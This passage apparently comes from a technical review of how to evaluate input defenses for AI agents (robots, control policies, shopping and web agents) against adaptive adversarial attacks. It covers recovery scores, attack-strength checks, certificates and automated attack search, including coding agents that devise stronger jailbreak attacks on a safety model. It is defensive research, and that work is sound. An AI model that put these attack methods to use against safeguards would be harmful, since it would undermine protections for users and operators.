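| DC-4 with more noise outside the attention mask | 89.2% | 80.8% | 8.4 |
| Diffusion at one fixed noise level (0.2) | 85.0% | 50.8% | 34.2 |
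| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 31.7 |
| Random noise, 16 | 39.6% | 12.1% | 27.5 |

DC-4 and JPEG have almost the same gap, but under an informed attack the agent chooses correctly on more than half of the pages with DC-4 and on about one in twelve with JPEG. DC-4 kept about two thirds of its grey-box accuracy and JPEG about a fifth. An operator wants a high adaptive result and a small gap, and the version of DC-4 with more noise has both. It lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for plain DC-4.

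If the undefended agent was right on the 17 pages where none of the original perturbations worked, its accuracy under them was 28%. JPEG's 8.3% is lower, which would make its adaptive recovery score negative. That wouldn't show that compression made the agent easier to attack, because the adaptive attack ran longer than the one that set the baseline. A fair baseline needs an equally long attack on the undefended agent.

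Sometimes a defense does make a system easier to attack. Gu and Rigazio found in 2014 that an autoencoder protected a digit classifier from attackers who didn't account for it, but the combined system was more vulnerable to an informed attacker than the classifier alone. Uesato and colleagues cite this as an early version of their result with the denoiser.

The share of the benefit lost is a useful companion to the gap:

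(Dₙ − Dₐ) / (Dₙ − A)

The share of the non-adaptive benefit that the adaptive attack removes doesn't depend on the clean return, which helps when a retrained agent makes the choice of C debatable. On Ant, this share is 66% for the autoencoder and 8% for vector quantization. In another test by Uesato and colleagues, JPEG at quality 75 kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet against a non-adaptive attack that reduced the undefended classifier to 0%. An attack through the compression reduced the defended accuracy to 0% as well. The gap was only 15 points, but the defense lost all of its benefit. The share is meaningless when the non-adaptive benefit is close to zero, so it can't replace the adaptive score either.

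The table below gives the verdict each combination supports. No standard cutoffs separate "small" from "large", but a gap within measurement error counts as small. The examples from Luu and colleagues are for PA-AD.

| Adaptive score | Gap | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | The defense held against both attackers, if the adaptive attack was a good one | Vector quantization on Walker2d |
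| Middling | Large | The benefit is real, but the non-adaptive test overstated it | Separate rounding on Walker2d |
| Near zero | Large | The protection depended on the attacker not knowing about it | Separate rounding on Inverted Pendulum |
| Near zero | Small | The defense did little against either attacker | Gaussian noise in *ARB4WM* |
| Negative | Any | The defense gave the informed attacker a new opening, or that attacker had more computation | Variational autoencoder on Inverted Pendulum |
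| Any | Negative | No verdict, because the adaptive attack did worse than the attack it could have copied | Variational autoencoder on Reacher |

Neither number shows whether the defense had an unfair advantage in both tests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes such a case with a guardrail, a filter that decides whether a language model should refuse a request. With the same attack, prompts and defense, the guardrail's benefit was significant in three of four settings or in none, depending on which text the test supplied to it internally. A stronger attack wouldn't have exposed this. An agent's denoiser would also have an unfair advantage if the tester gave it the true first state of every episode, which it won't have in use. Both of its recovery scores would be too high, but the gap between them might still look acceptable.

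### Do real attackers know the defense?

Many practitioners doubt they will ever face the kind of attacker that adaptive tests simulate. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites extensive evidence that attackers use simple tactics to subvert machine learning systems, and says that security teams have given adversarial defenses low priority as a result. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the objection to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't read such a system's gradients and can't easily query it, and its features constrain each other, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper concludes that resource-intensive defenses against gradient attacks bring little benefit there.

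There is also direct evidence that attackers do worse when they don't know about a preprocessing step. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) studied attackers who can only submit images and see the model's decision. Adding a single preprocessing step before the model, such as resizing or compression, made the best of these attacks up to seven times less effective.

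I think the objection is right about most attacks today, but an attacker can adapt to a defense without computing a gradient. A seller who wants shopping agents to choose a product can upload a photo, watch the sales, change the photo and try again. The seller doesn't need to know that a purifier exists, because each photo they upload already passes through it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a similar attacker, who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best.

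An attacker who doesn't know the defense may also discover it. In the same work as the sevenfold result, Sitawarin and colleagues built an attack that identifies which preprocessing steps a service uses, and further attacks that bypass those steps once they are known. An attacker can also guess, since the number of popular defenses is limited. An attacker who can't identify the defense can make perturbations that survive several likely ones, as Lin and colleagues did by making theirs robust to a range of JPEG qualities.

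### The reply from Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptography has had a rule for this situation since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published it. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs, describes it as the principle that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

The principle is that security shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing the design, even if some of them don't. An operator can replace a leaked key in minutes, but a leaked defense may take months to replace, and the operator may not notice the leak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), on attacks against language models, gives a second reason. If the test attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, the result reflects the defense's strength rather than the attacker's limitations.

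The adaptive score also generalizes further than the non-adaptive score, which applies only to attackers who resemble the one in the test. If the adaptive attack is close to the best possible, no attacker within the same budget can do much more harm, whatever they know.

Adaptive tests are especially important when a defense's design is public. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) examines a defense for programs that compress images with neural networks. An earlier study had tested the defense only against attackers who ignored it. The 2026 paper calls that unrealistic because the designs of standard compression formats are public, and adds tests with fully informed attackers. The same reasoning applies to JPEG compression in front of a web agent and to any purifier with published code.

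### Weighing the two scores

An operator who expects both kinds of attacker can use the gap directly. If a share q of attacks takes the defense into account, the expected recovery is

Rec(non-adaptive) − q · Gap

On Walker2d, separate rounding has a higher expected recovery than vector quantization when fewer than about 39% of attacks are informed. It also has a higher clean return (6,266 compared with 5,455), so an operator who faces few informed attackers might reasonably choose it.

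q is a guess and can change quickly. The first attacker to get past a defense may need weeks, but anyone can then copy the perturbation or script that worked. Past attackers may also have used simple tactics only because those were enough. I would use this formula to decide whether a cheap filter is worth adding, and the adaptive score to decide whether the agent can be trusted with something valuable.

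### When a grey-box claim is legitimate

A claim about uninformed attackers is legitimate if the operator has reason to expect them to stay uninformed. A secret key is the clearest case. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a fixed string of secret bits. The adaptive attacker in its test plan knows the whole design except those bits, and treats them as random draws from distributions the defender might plausibly have used. This test follows Kerckhoffs's principle because only the key is unknown. The operator must still protect the key and check that repeated queries don't reveal it.

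The non-adaptive score is the relevant measurement when attackers can't adapt to a defense or have little reason to. A perturbation printed on a poster last year doesn't change when a robot's operator installs a new filter, even if the attacker learns about the filter. An attacker who aims one perturbation at thousands of different agents has little reason to tune it to any of them. Uesato and colleagues credit the guided denoiser with real progress against attackers who don't know the defense, although it failed completely against those who do.

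An evaluator can also separately test intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows that the agent uses JPEG but not at what quality. For defenses that alter a language model's output to stop competitors from training copies on it, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) similarly recommends that developers report results under several sets of assumptions about the attacker, with budgets that reflect what real attackers can do. It found that a defense could work well under one set of assumptions and fail under another, where a single-token prefix was enough to neutralize it.

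### How to word the claim

A grey-box claim should state what the attacker knew, what the attacker didn't know, the budget and the result. If there was an adaptive test, its result belongs in the same sentence or the next one. For DC-4, an accurate version would be:

The agent chose correctly on 87.5% of 60 pages (95% interval 79.2 to 94.2) when attackers knew its model but not the purifier and could change one product photo by up to 64/255. When attackers also knew the purifier, accuracy was at most 57.5% (45.0 to 70.0).

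It would be inaccurate to write "DC-4 makes shopping agents robust" or "DC-4 resists white-box attacks". Readers could assume from the second claim that the attacker had white-box access to the purifier. If nobody has run an adaptive test, researchers should say so and avoid words such as "secure" and "robust" until somebody has.

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) is a good example to follow. It tests a defense against attackers who use a chip's power consumption to infer what images the chip is processing. The defense alters the data by a fixed, public rule. At its strongest setting, the defense held one attacker's accuracy to 45.5%, but accuracy rose to 56.5% when the attacker retrained on data altered by the same rule. The paper states, "We therefore do not claim security against an adaptive adversary", and calls such a rule obfuscation.

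## Checking that the adaptive attack was strong enough

DC-4's accuracy against informed attackers is "at most" 57.5% because a better attack might lower it further. An attack that makes a defended agent fail disproves the claim that the agent withstands attacks within the attack's budget, and anyone can rerun the attack to confirm the failure. When an attack fails, the agent's return alone doesn't show whether the defense is strong or the attack is poor.

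*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack as an upper bound on robustness and a certificate, a mathematical guarantee, as a lower bound. Suppose an agent still wins 70% of its games under the best attack anyone has found, and a proof guarantees at least 40% under any attack within the budget. The agent's true worst case is then between 40% and 70%, and better attacks or proofs can narrow that range. Most input defenses have no certificate, so evaluators can only lower the upper bound by finding stronger attacks.

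The upper bound can stay far too high for years. Mujkanovic and colleagues reviewed 49 defenses for graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them, and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. They picked seven popular defenses before running any experiments and built an attack for each. All seven were less robust than their developers had reported, and some did worse than an undefended network.

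### When the adaptive attack does less damage

A negative adaptive gap means that the attacker did worse after learning about the defense. Xiong and colleagues reported several such results for their detect-and-denoise defense. The table shows results for the "opposite attack", which pushes the action as far as possible from the agent's own choice, on two robots with TD3 policies. Xiong and colleagues published the adaptive results as percentage changes, and the adaptive returns and scores are calculated from those.

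| | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Clean return, no defense | 3,607 | about 5,804 |
| Attacked, no defense | 390 | 603 |
| Defended, attack ignores the defense | 2,219 | 3,516 |
| Change when the attack includes the defense | +63% | −28% |
| Defended, attack includes the defense | 3,617 | 2,532 |
| Non-adaptive recovery score | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Adaptive recovery score | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Gap | −0.43 | 0.19 |

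The Ant result is what we would expect from an informed attacker. The Hopper result can't be the worst case, because the defended robot earned more reward under the adaptive attack (3,617) than with no attack (3,506).

The pattern extends beyond Hopper. Across ten agents and four attacks, the adaptive version left the agent with a higher return in 23 of 40 cases. The average change in return was an increase of 2.6%.

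Xiong and colleagues explain that the adaptive attack is harder because it has to mislead the policy and the detector at the same time, and both the detector and the denoiser use random numbers. That explains why this attack did poorly, but an informed attacker could still use the original opposite attack and hold the robot to 2,219.

Taking the lower of the two returns gives Hopper an adaptive score of 0.57 and a gap of zero. Applying this rule to all 40 cases changes the average gain of 2.6% to an average loss of 6.5%. A gap of zero obtained this way means only that nobody has yet found an attack that improves on the old one, not that the defense held up against an informed attacker.

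The published formulas suggest a reason for the attack's poor results. The detector raises an alarm when its reconstruction is too far from the observation it received, so the attack should keep that distance small, as the paper's main text says. But the appendix has the attack maximize the distance between the reconstruction and the true observation. On Hopper, the attacked observation that the detector receives is within 0.075 of the true one. If the attack pushes the reconstruction 0.5 away from the true observation, the reconstruction is at least 0.425 away from the attacked one. So if the code follows the appendix, the attack was making alarms more likely.

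The attack's two aims also conflict. If it evades the detector, the agent receives the altered observation directly, but the attack computed its perturbation for an agent that receives the denoised version. The formulas also omit EOT's averaging over the defense's random draws. A corrected attack might still fail, but these flaws mean the defense hasn't yet had a good adaptive test.

### Checks that can expose a weak attack

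A weak attack can produce a negative gap, which is easy to spot, but it can also produce a small positive gap that looks reasonable. Evaluators therefore need to test the attack itself.

| Check | Sign of a weak attack | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same attack on the undefended agent | It fails there too | A bug, or a loss that doesn't match the attacker's goal |
| Run more iterations | The return keeps falling | The attack stopped too early |
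| Restart from other random points | Some starts do far more damage than others | The search gets stuck |
| Average over more random draws | The return falls | Noise in the defense dominates the gradient |
| Raise the budget | The return stays level or rises | The gradient points in a useless direction |
| Reuse perturbations built without the defense | They do more damage than the adaptive ones | The adaptive loss or gradient is wrong |
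| Search with queries instead of gradients | The query attack does more damage | Gradient masking |
| Add random noise within the budget | Noise does as much damage as the attack | The gradient carries almost no information |

Passing all of these checks doesn't prove that an attack is the best possible. An attack can still converge on a poor result if its loss is a poor measure of the attacker's goal.

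Lin and colleagues ran several of the checks on two purifiers for shopping agents, DC-4 and a simpler one that uses a single fixed noise level. For the convergence check, they continued the adaptive attack on 20 pages from 60 iterations to 180, with smaller steps toward the end. They also added one restart of 100 iterations with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0% with DC-4 (change of −2.5 points, 95% interval −7.5 to 0.0) and from 95.0% to 80.0% with the fixed noise level (change of −15.0 points, 95% interval −30.0 to −2.5).

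So the original attack had probably come close to its limit against DC-4 but not against the fixed noise level. In the main test, which used 60 iterations, DC-4 kept 57.5% and the fixed level 50.8%. Both figures are upper bounds, but the fixed level's is probably further above its true value, so DC-4's true lead is probably larger than the measured one.

The main test counted the worst of three perturbations on each page, and DC-4 kept 57.5% accuracy. Accuracy on these 20 pages started far higher, so the check probably followed only one of the three. The other two might have done more damage with more iterations.

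Lin and colleagues also tried averaging over eight random draws per iteration instead of two. This left accuracy unchanged with the fixed noise level and lowered it by 2.5 points with DC-4, so two draws seem to have been nearly enough here.

For the budget check, they attacked ten pages at four budgets:

| Budget | DC-4 | Fixed noise level |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
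| 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

The large drop in accuracy at 128/255 is reassuring. That budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to half the full range, which should be enough to make the wrong product look roughly like the requested one. If accuracy had stayed at 70%, the gradients would almost certainly have been useless. The flat stretch from 8/255 to 24/255 is harder to interpret, because a five-point difference corresponds to only half a page. A result at 64/255, the budget of the main test, would have been more useful than one at a third small budget.

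Neither check covers the version of DC-4 that adds more noise outside the regions of high attention. That version had the best adaptive accuracy in the study, 80.8%, so the checks matter most there.

Attacks can stop too early even when the agent has no defense. In a separate experiment on undefended agents, Lin and colleagues changed only the strokes of letters in photographs. One run of 60 iterations succeeded on 25 of 50 images. Another 120 iterations and a restart on the images where the first run had failed raised the total to 32. This is one more reason to give both attackers the same computation.

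### Borrowing from other attacks

An easy first test is to run the defense on perturbations built for another model. Mujkanovic and colleagues collected the altered networks from all their attacks and suggest using them as a "unit test" that any robust model should pass before a full adaptive evaluation. Developers of input defenses could keep a similar library of old perturbations. If a new defense fails on one of them, no new attack is needed to show that it is weak.

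Reusing a perturbation from another model can also help when an attack's search gets stuck. One of the seven defenses, ProGNN, repairs the network's links while the model trains. The strongest attack quickly stalled against it, so Mujkanovic and colleagues started from a perturbation they had found on an undefended model. Another attack on ProGNN worked only when the model was trained with the same random seed as in the attack. They fixed this by training several copies with different seeds and picking one at random for each attack step. A perturbation tuned to a purifier's random draws may fail in the same way, so the final test should always use new draws.

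Small technical choices also affected how well the attacks worked. One attack got stronger when plain gradient descent replaced Adam, a popular optimizer. Some attacks failed because the program divided by tiny numbers. Because attacks like these need tuning, a developer who spends months tuning the defense and only an afternoon tuning the attack will probably overestimate the defense. The first working attack took about half an hour for one defense and three days for another.

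### When the attack never starts learning

Some attacks improve by trial and error. They try a perturbation or a piece of text, receive a reward if it works, and adjust. If every attempt fails, every reward is zero and the attack has nothing to learn from.

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to ignore instructions planted in the data they read. They tried an adaptive attack with PISmith, an optimizer that repeatedly queries the agent and rewrites the planted text, but its reward stayed at exactly zero for most combinations of model and defense. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", left the runs out of their results, and limited their claim to attackers who don't adapt.

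This is the right way to treat such a failure, though a follow-up would be more informative. An evaluator can start the optimizer from a text that sometimes works, or reward partial progress, such as a higher probability that the agent begins the attacker's action. The evaluator can also train the attack on a weakened defense, then gradually restore the defense to full strength. If the optimizer also fails against the undefended agent, the evaluator needs to fix the attack before drawing a conclusion about the defense.

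In a milder case, *APEX* (2026), a paper on another defense for language-model agents, found that an adaptive attack called AutoDojo did little better than the original attacks on one benchmark. The paper therefore leaves that combination out of its adaptive results and states that a broader evaluation would need other attack strategies. Omitting a weak attack avoids overclaiming, but readers don't see the result. It would be better to publish it, label the attack as weak, and use the defense's lowest result under any attack as the current upper bound on its robustness.

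### Taking the worst result in each case

An evaluator with several attacks can average the agent's scores under each attack and report the lowest average, or take the agent's lowest score in each case and average those. If two attacks each succeed on opposite halves of the cases, the first method gives an accuracy of 50% and the second gives 0%. An attacker who can test both attacks before uploading a photo would reduce accuracy to 0%.

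Lin and colleagues use the second method. One of their extra tests shows how much a single additional attack can change the results. They added an APGD perturbation, built without knowledge of any defense, to the eight existing ones for each page. DC-4's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 86.7%. Among simple alternatives that reduce accuracy on clean pages by a similar amount, such as JPEG at quality 60, the best accuracy fell from 40.0% to 16.7%.

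The extra attack also reduces the adaptive gap. JPEG at quality 60 now keeps at most 16.7% in the non-adaptive test, so its gap falls from 31.7 points to at most 8.4. A better attack with no knowledge of the defense could do most of the damage that had seemed to require that knowledge. Both attacks need checking, because a weak adaptive attack makes the gap too small and a weak non-adaptive attack makes it too large.

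Different attackers also find different weaknesses in agents that read text. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models, observe the replies and change their approach. Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best single attacker, though they made three times as many attempts. The success rate also rose from 0% to 1% in the first round to 7.9% to 16.8% within 15 rounds. A test that used one attacker, or stopped after one round, would have missed many of the weaknesses.

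In control tasks, returns vary between episodes, so keeping the lowest return for each starting condition exaggerates the damage. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the attack for each starting condition in one set of runs and then measure its effect in new runs.

### How uncertain the result is

The result for a learned defense depends on randomness in the defense's training, the search for an attack and the test episodes. Running more episodes reduces only the effect of randomness in the episodes.

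Dhouib and colleagues trained their defense three times with different seeds. On one benchmark, with the model Gemma, the attack success rate averaged 1.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between training runs. An earlier defense, SecAlign++, averaged 1.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If each had been trained only once, either defense could have looked better. The same problem affects learned purifiers and denoisers, and many tests of them use only one trained copy.

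A small test in which every attack fails is also weak evidence that the true success rate is low. If that rate is s, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − s)ⁿ. After 20 failures, success rates up to about 14% are still compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. After 60 failures the limit is about 5%, and after 300 it is about 1%.

Lin and colleagues compute their intervals with a paired bootstrap. For a gap measured on 60 pages, the method works as follows:

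1. Draw 60 pages at random from the original 60, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the accuracy on those pages under both attacks, and subtract.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and keep the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Using the same drawn pages for both attacks makes the comparison paired, so pages that are difficult under any attack mostly cancel out.

DC-4's gap of 30 points is about 18 of the 60 pages. Because the adaptive result includes the original perturbation, a page that the agent gets wrong in the non-adaptive test should also count as wrong in the adaptive one, unless randomness in the purifier changes the outcome. The gap is therefore the share of pages that only the adaptive attack breaks, with a rough 95% interval of 18 to 42 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give an interval of 15 to 45 points.

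For a gap between recovery scores, the evaluator should recompute all four returns in every bootstrap sample, because the clean return and the undefended attacked return are uncertain too. Take the agent from the earlier example, with returns of 900 on clean observations, 100 under attack without a defense, and 700 and 500 with the defense under the two attacks. Its gap is 0.25. If each defended return has a standard error of 40 and the errors are independent, the interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.39. If pairing gives the two errors a correlation of 0.75, it narrows to about 0.18 to 0.32. (These figures ignore errors in the other two returns, which would widen both intervals a little.)

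Pairing works well for web pages because the page stays the same under both attacks. It may help less with robots, since two episodes with the same seed can diverge after a few dozen steps.

If the evaluator reports the lowest of several results, they have to repeat that choice in every bootstrap sample. Lin and colleagues do this when they compare DC-4 with the best of the simple defenses. Fixing the best defense in advance would ignore the possibility that a different one might have performed best on other pages.

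An interval accounts for chance variation in the test but not for untried attacks. DC-4's accuracy against the best possible attack could therefore be below 45%, even though its interval under the adaptive attack is 45.0% to 70.0%.

### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every attack within a stated budget. Randomized smoothing, the most common way to get one for a large network, adds random noise to the input. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the clean and attacked inputs are hard to tell apart once the noise is added, so the network can't behave very differently on the two.

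The standard proof covers a single input and assumes that the attacker's change shifts the noise without altering its shape. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the proof fails for agents. In an episode, the attacker sees how the agent responded to earlier noise and can base the next change on that response, so the combined distribution can take a different shape.

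Certifying each step separately doesn't solve the problem well either. If the certificates prove that no action in the episode can change, the return can't change. But if the attacker can change even one action, including a harmless one, per-step certificates guarantee nothing useful about the return.

Kumar and colleagues instead certify the result of the whole episode. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each observation. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and can spend it on whichever steps it likes. If the agent succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks, then its probability of success under any such attack is at least

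Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof shows that even an attacker who adapts at every step can't beat this bound. An attacker could reach it by using the whole budget on one number in the first observation.

For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time with the noise on, the formula gives:

| B/σ | Guaranteed success rate |
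|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 9% |

More noise strengthens the guarantee for a given p, but it also makes the task harder and lowers p.

Computing the certificate doesn't require an attack. Kumar and colleagues ran each smoothed agent for 10,000 unattacked episodes and used a 95% confidence limit in place of the unknown true performance. For games with a range of scores, they estimated the probability of scoring below each value, applied the bound to each probability and combined the results into a guaranteed minimum for the average score. With 10,000 episodes, the estimated probabilities are accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points, compared with almost 14 for 100 episodes.

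In Pong and in Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average for the smoothed agent was higher than the average an undefended agent achieved under a practical attack, so the guarantee was strong enough to show a benefit. Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, which did far better than guaranteed. They say it isn't clear whether the guarantee is loose or the attack was weak. They prove that some agent and environment would do exactly as badly as the guarantee allows, but a particular Pong agent may be much safer than that.

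The guarantee also covers only attacks much smaller than the pixel budgets used elsewhere. The Pong test lasted one point, about 100 frames of 84 × 84 pixels. An attacker who changes every pixel in every frame by ε uses a total budget of 840ε. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, this is about 3.3 even when ε is 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. To guarantee the 74% in the table against this attack, the noise would need a standard deviation of 3.3, which would obscure the picture.

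Longer episodes make this worse, because making the same change to four times as many frames doubles the total. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong.

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained tighter guarantees for the same kind of attacker, especially at larger budgets in the Atari game Freeway, though the advantage shrank as the noise increased. It also certifies agents against changes to their actions. The paper contrasts its approach with CROP, a method from the same period as policy smoothing, which can also certify total reward but concentrates on certifying each step against an attacker who doesn't adapt. Readers who see the word "certified" should therefore check whether the guarantee covers single actions or the whole return, and whether it allows the attacker to react to what the agent does.

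In principle, a certificate could cover a purifier too. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent works and allows it to have memory, so an evaluator could add the noise first and treat the purifier and the policy together as the agent. A good purifier might keep p high at noise levels where the policy alone would fail. But the evaluator would have to run the purifier at every step of thousands of episodes, which is slow if the purifier is a diffusion model.

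### Automated attack search

When no useful certificate exists, the tightness of the upper bound depends on how much effort went into the attack, and people have done most of that work themselves. Automating it could make strong adaptive tests routine. The work suits automation because a program can check whether an attack succeeded by running the defense on the altered inputs.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write attacks that break defenses. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defenses for image classifiers and 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course. A model received each defense's code and had to write an attack that cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its level on clean images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the simplified defenses, breaking 18 of the 24, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best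 on the published ones, breaking 11 of the 51.

Carlini and colleagues split the job into steps, which shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck:

| Step | Real defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an input | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a repeated attack work | 11 |

Many failures were unrelated to security. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Other failures also mislead human evaluators. In one case, the model replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixels, which was nonzero but useless. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the model never found the right fix.

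These results date from March 2025, and language models have improved greatly since then. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents existing attacks on language models, their results, and a fixed computing budget for each test. The agents proposed new attack algorithms, tested them and built on the best, with no human involved. Their algorithms outperformed all 30-plus existing methods. Against one safety model, they succeeded up to 80% of the time on requests they hadn't trained on, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms.

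*WMAttack* (May 2026) applies automated search to the kind of world-model agents that *ARB4WM* tests. It proposes attack settings, measures the damage and uses the result to refine the next proposal, within a limited number of evaluations. On Atari games and the DeepMind Control Suite, it found stronger attacks than either random search or a method modeled on *Claudini*.

To test an input defense, an evaluator could give an automated attack-search system the complete defended agent and let it search for the attack that lowers the agent's return the most. The evaluator should fix the number of attempts in advance, give the non-adaptive attack the same number, and rerun the best attack on new episodes. If the search finds nothing, a successful attack may still exist, so a good control is to run the same system on a defense with a known weakness and see whether it finds the weakness.

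## Applying the test to robots and to agents that read web pages

Two papers from November 2026 test input defenses on the robot model OpenVLA. Both use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks in four suites, and attack the model with an adversarial patch in the camera image. OpenVLA succeeds about 68% of the time without the patch and almost never with it.

### Two defenses against patches in a robot's view

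The defense in *RECLAIM* uses the robot model's own attention to find the patch. It picks out regions that keep drawing attention when the arm's known position doesn't explain why. It then tries nine kinds of local edit, such as blurring a region or filling it in from its surroundings. It chooses the edit that most reduces attention to the region, with a bonus for edits that also reduce uncertainty in the model's next action. It runs a full search only every 20 steps and normally keeps the chosen edit in between.

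*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* compares two estimates of where a robot's arm is. One comes from joint sensors, which a patch can't alter, and the other from the robot model's visual features. If the two disagree too much, the defense masks the parts of the image that contribute most to the disagreement.

The papers share four attacks. UADA pushes the arm's movements as far as possible from the correct ones, and UPA targets the direction of the movements. EDPA, which Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, distorts the output of the model's visual encoder and needs access only to the encoders. RFAS is a patch designed to transfer between models. The table gives success rates under each attack and the recovery scores computed from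 them.

| Attack | *RECLAIM*: off → on | Score | Consistency defense: off → on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | 0.0% → 52.9% | 0.77 | 0.0% → 64.3% | 0.94 |
| UPA | 8.8% → 38.3% | 0.49 | 4.8% → 61.5% | 0.90 |
| EDPA | 3.3% → 53.8% | 0.77 | 0.3% → 62.0% | 0.91 |
| RFAS | 0.0% → 54.6% | 0.79 | 0.0% → 63.0% | 0.93 |

These scores are based on clean success rates of 68.75% and 68.0%. In the first paper's test, an earlier patch remover, PAD, raised success under UADA to 40.83%, a score of 0.59.

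The consistency defense scores higher on all four attacks, which did similar damage to the undefended robot in both papers. But the patches may differ in size and position, and the second paper describes its test episodes as ones "with adversarial attacks detected by our VPC detector". If those episodes exclude attacks the detector missed, the second paper's scores are somewhat too high.

It also includes a small test in which a real robot arm had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with a patch in view, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defense. The recovery score is therefore 0.79, though with so few trials it could easily be off by 0.2.

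A good score on one robot model may not carry over to another. On the NORA model, UADA lowered success from 61.25% to 37.08%, and *RECLAIM* raised it only to 40.12%, for a score of 0.13. The consistency defense did much better on its second model, π₀, with scores from 0.81 to 1.02 under four attacks. The 1.02 is weak evidence, because that attack lowered the undefended robot's success by only 10.5 points.

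### What the robot defenses cost

As a noise control, *RECLAIM* shuffled the pixels of the UADA patch. The undefended robot still succeeded 69.58% of the time, so the damage comes from the patch's pattern and not from covering part of the scene. Turning on the defense lowered success to 61.25%. With a plain grey square instead, the defense lowered success by a similar amount, 8.75 points. With no patch, it lowered success by only 1.25 points, but a workplace full of stickers and labels may be closer to the shuffled-patch test.

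Most of the loss comes from the suite of long tasks, where success on clean images fell from 50% to 30%. Each of those figures comes from only 20 runs. But the shuffled and grey patches each lowered success by 25 points on the same suite, across 60 runs, so the loss is probably real.

The average decision takes 549 milliseconds with the defense and 265 without it. With the defense, ordinary steps take about 263 milliseconds, but steps with a full search take nearly 5.9 seconds, during which a real arm would have to stop or keep moving without new instructions.

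The consistency defense wrongly flags an average of 1.7% of clean frames on OpenVLA, which is about five false alarms in a 300-step episode. They seem to do little harm, since the clean success rate didn't change.

### Whether the patches took the defense into account

*RECLAIM* reused patches generated beforehand without accounting for the defense, so every score in the paper is non-adaptive and readers can't compute an adaptive gap. An adaptive test would optimize the patch through the whole defense, including its memory of earlier edits. When *RECLAIM* removed that memory and let the defense choose again at every step, success under UADA fell from 52.92% to 4.17%.

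The consistency paper includes two versions of an adaptive test, both on one of the four suites. In the first, the UADA patch had to leave the model's features for the arm intact. In the second, the attacker knew how the detector worked and also tried to keep the detector's score low. Both constraints weakened the attack, and patches that evaded the detector did little more harm than random noise.

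This is good evidence that the detector makes an attacker's job harder, but the paper doesn't give an adaptive recovery score. It plots detection and attack strength without reporting the defended robot's success rate under the adaptive patches. The test also leaves out the masking step, so it doesn't cover an attacker who triggers the alarm but looks for a patch that still misleads the robot after masking. The paper also acknowledges that an attack on how the model perceives objects, rather than the arm, might not raise an alarm.

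### Attack success rate in place of return

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's, or in addition to them.

These tasks usually have no return, so evaluators report the attack success rate instead. Because a higher rate is worse, the adaptive gap is the success rate of adaptive attacks minus that of attacks that ignore the defense. The recovery score can use the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes in place of return.

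Most papers compare adaptive attacks with static ones, which are fixed texts from earlier work. Static attacks are usually weaker than the non-adaptive attacks on robots, because nobody has optimized them even against the undefended agent. The difference between static and adaptive attack success rates therefore combines the benefits of knowing the defense and of optimizing the attack at all.

### Twelve defenses against a determined attacker

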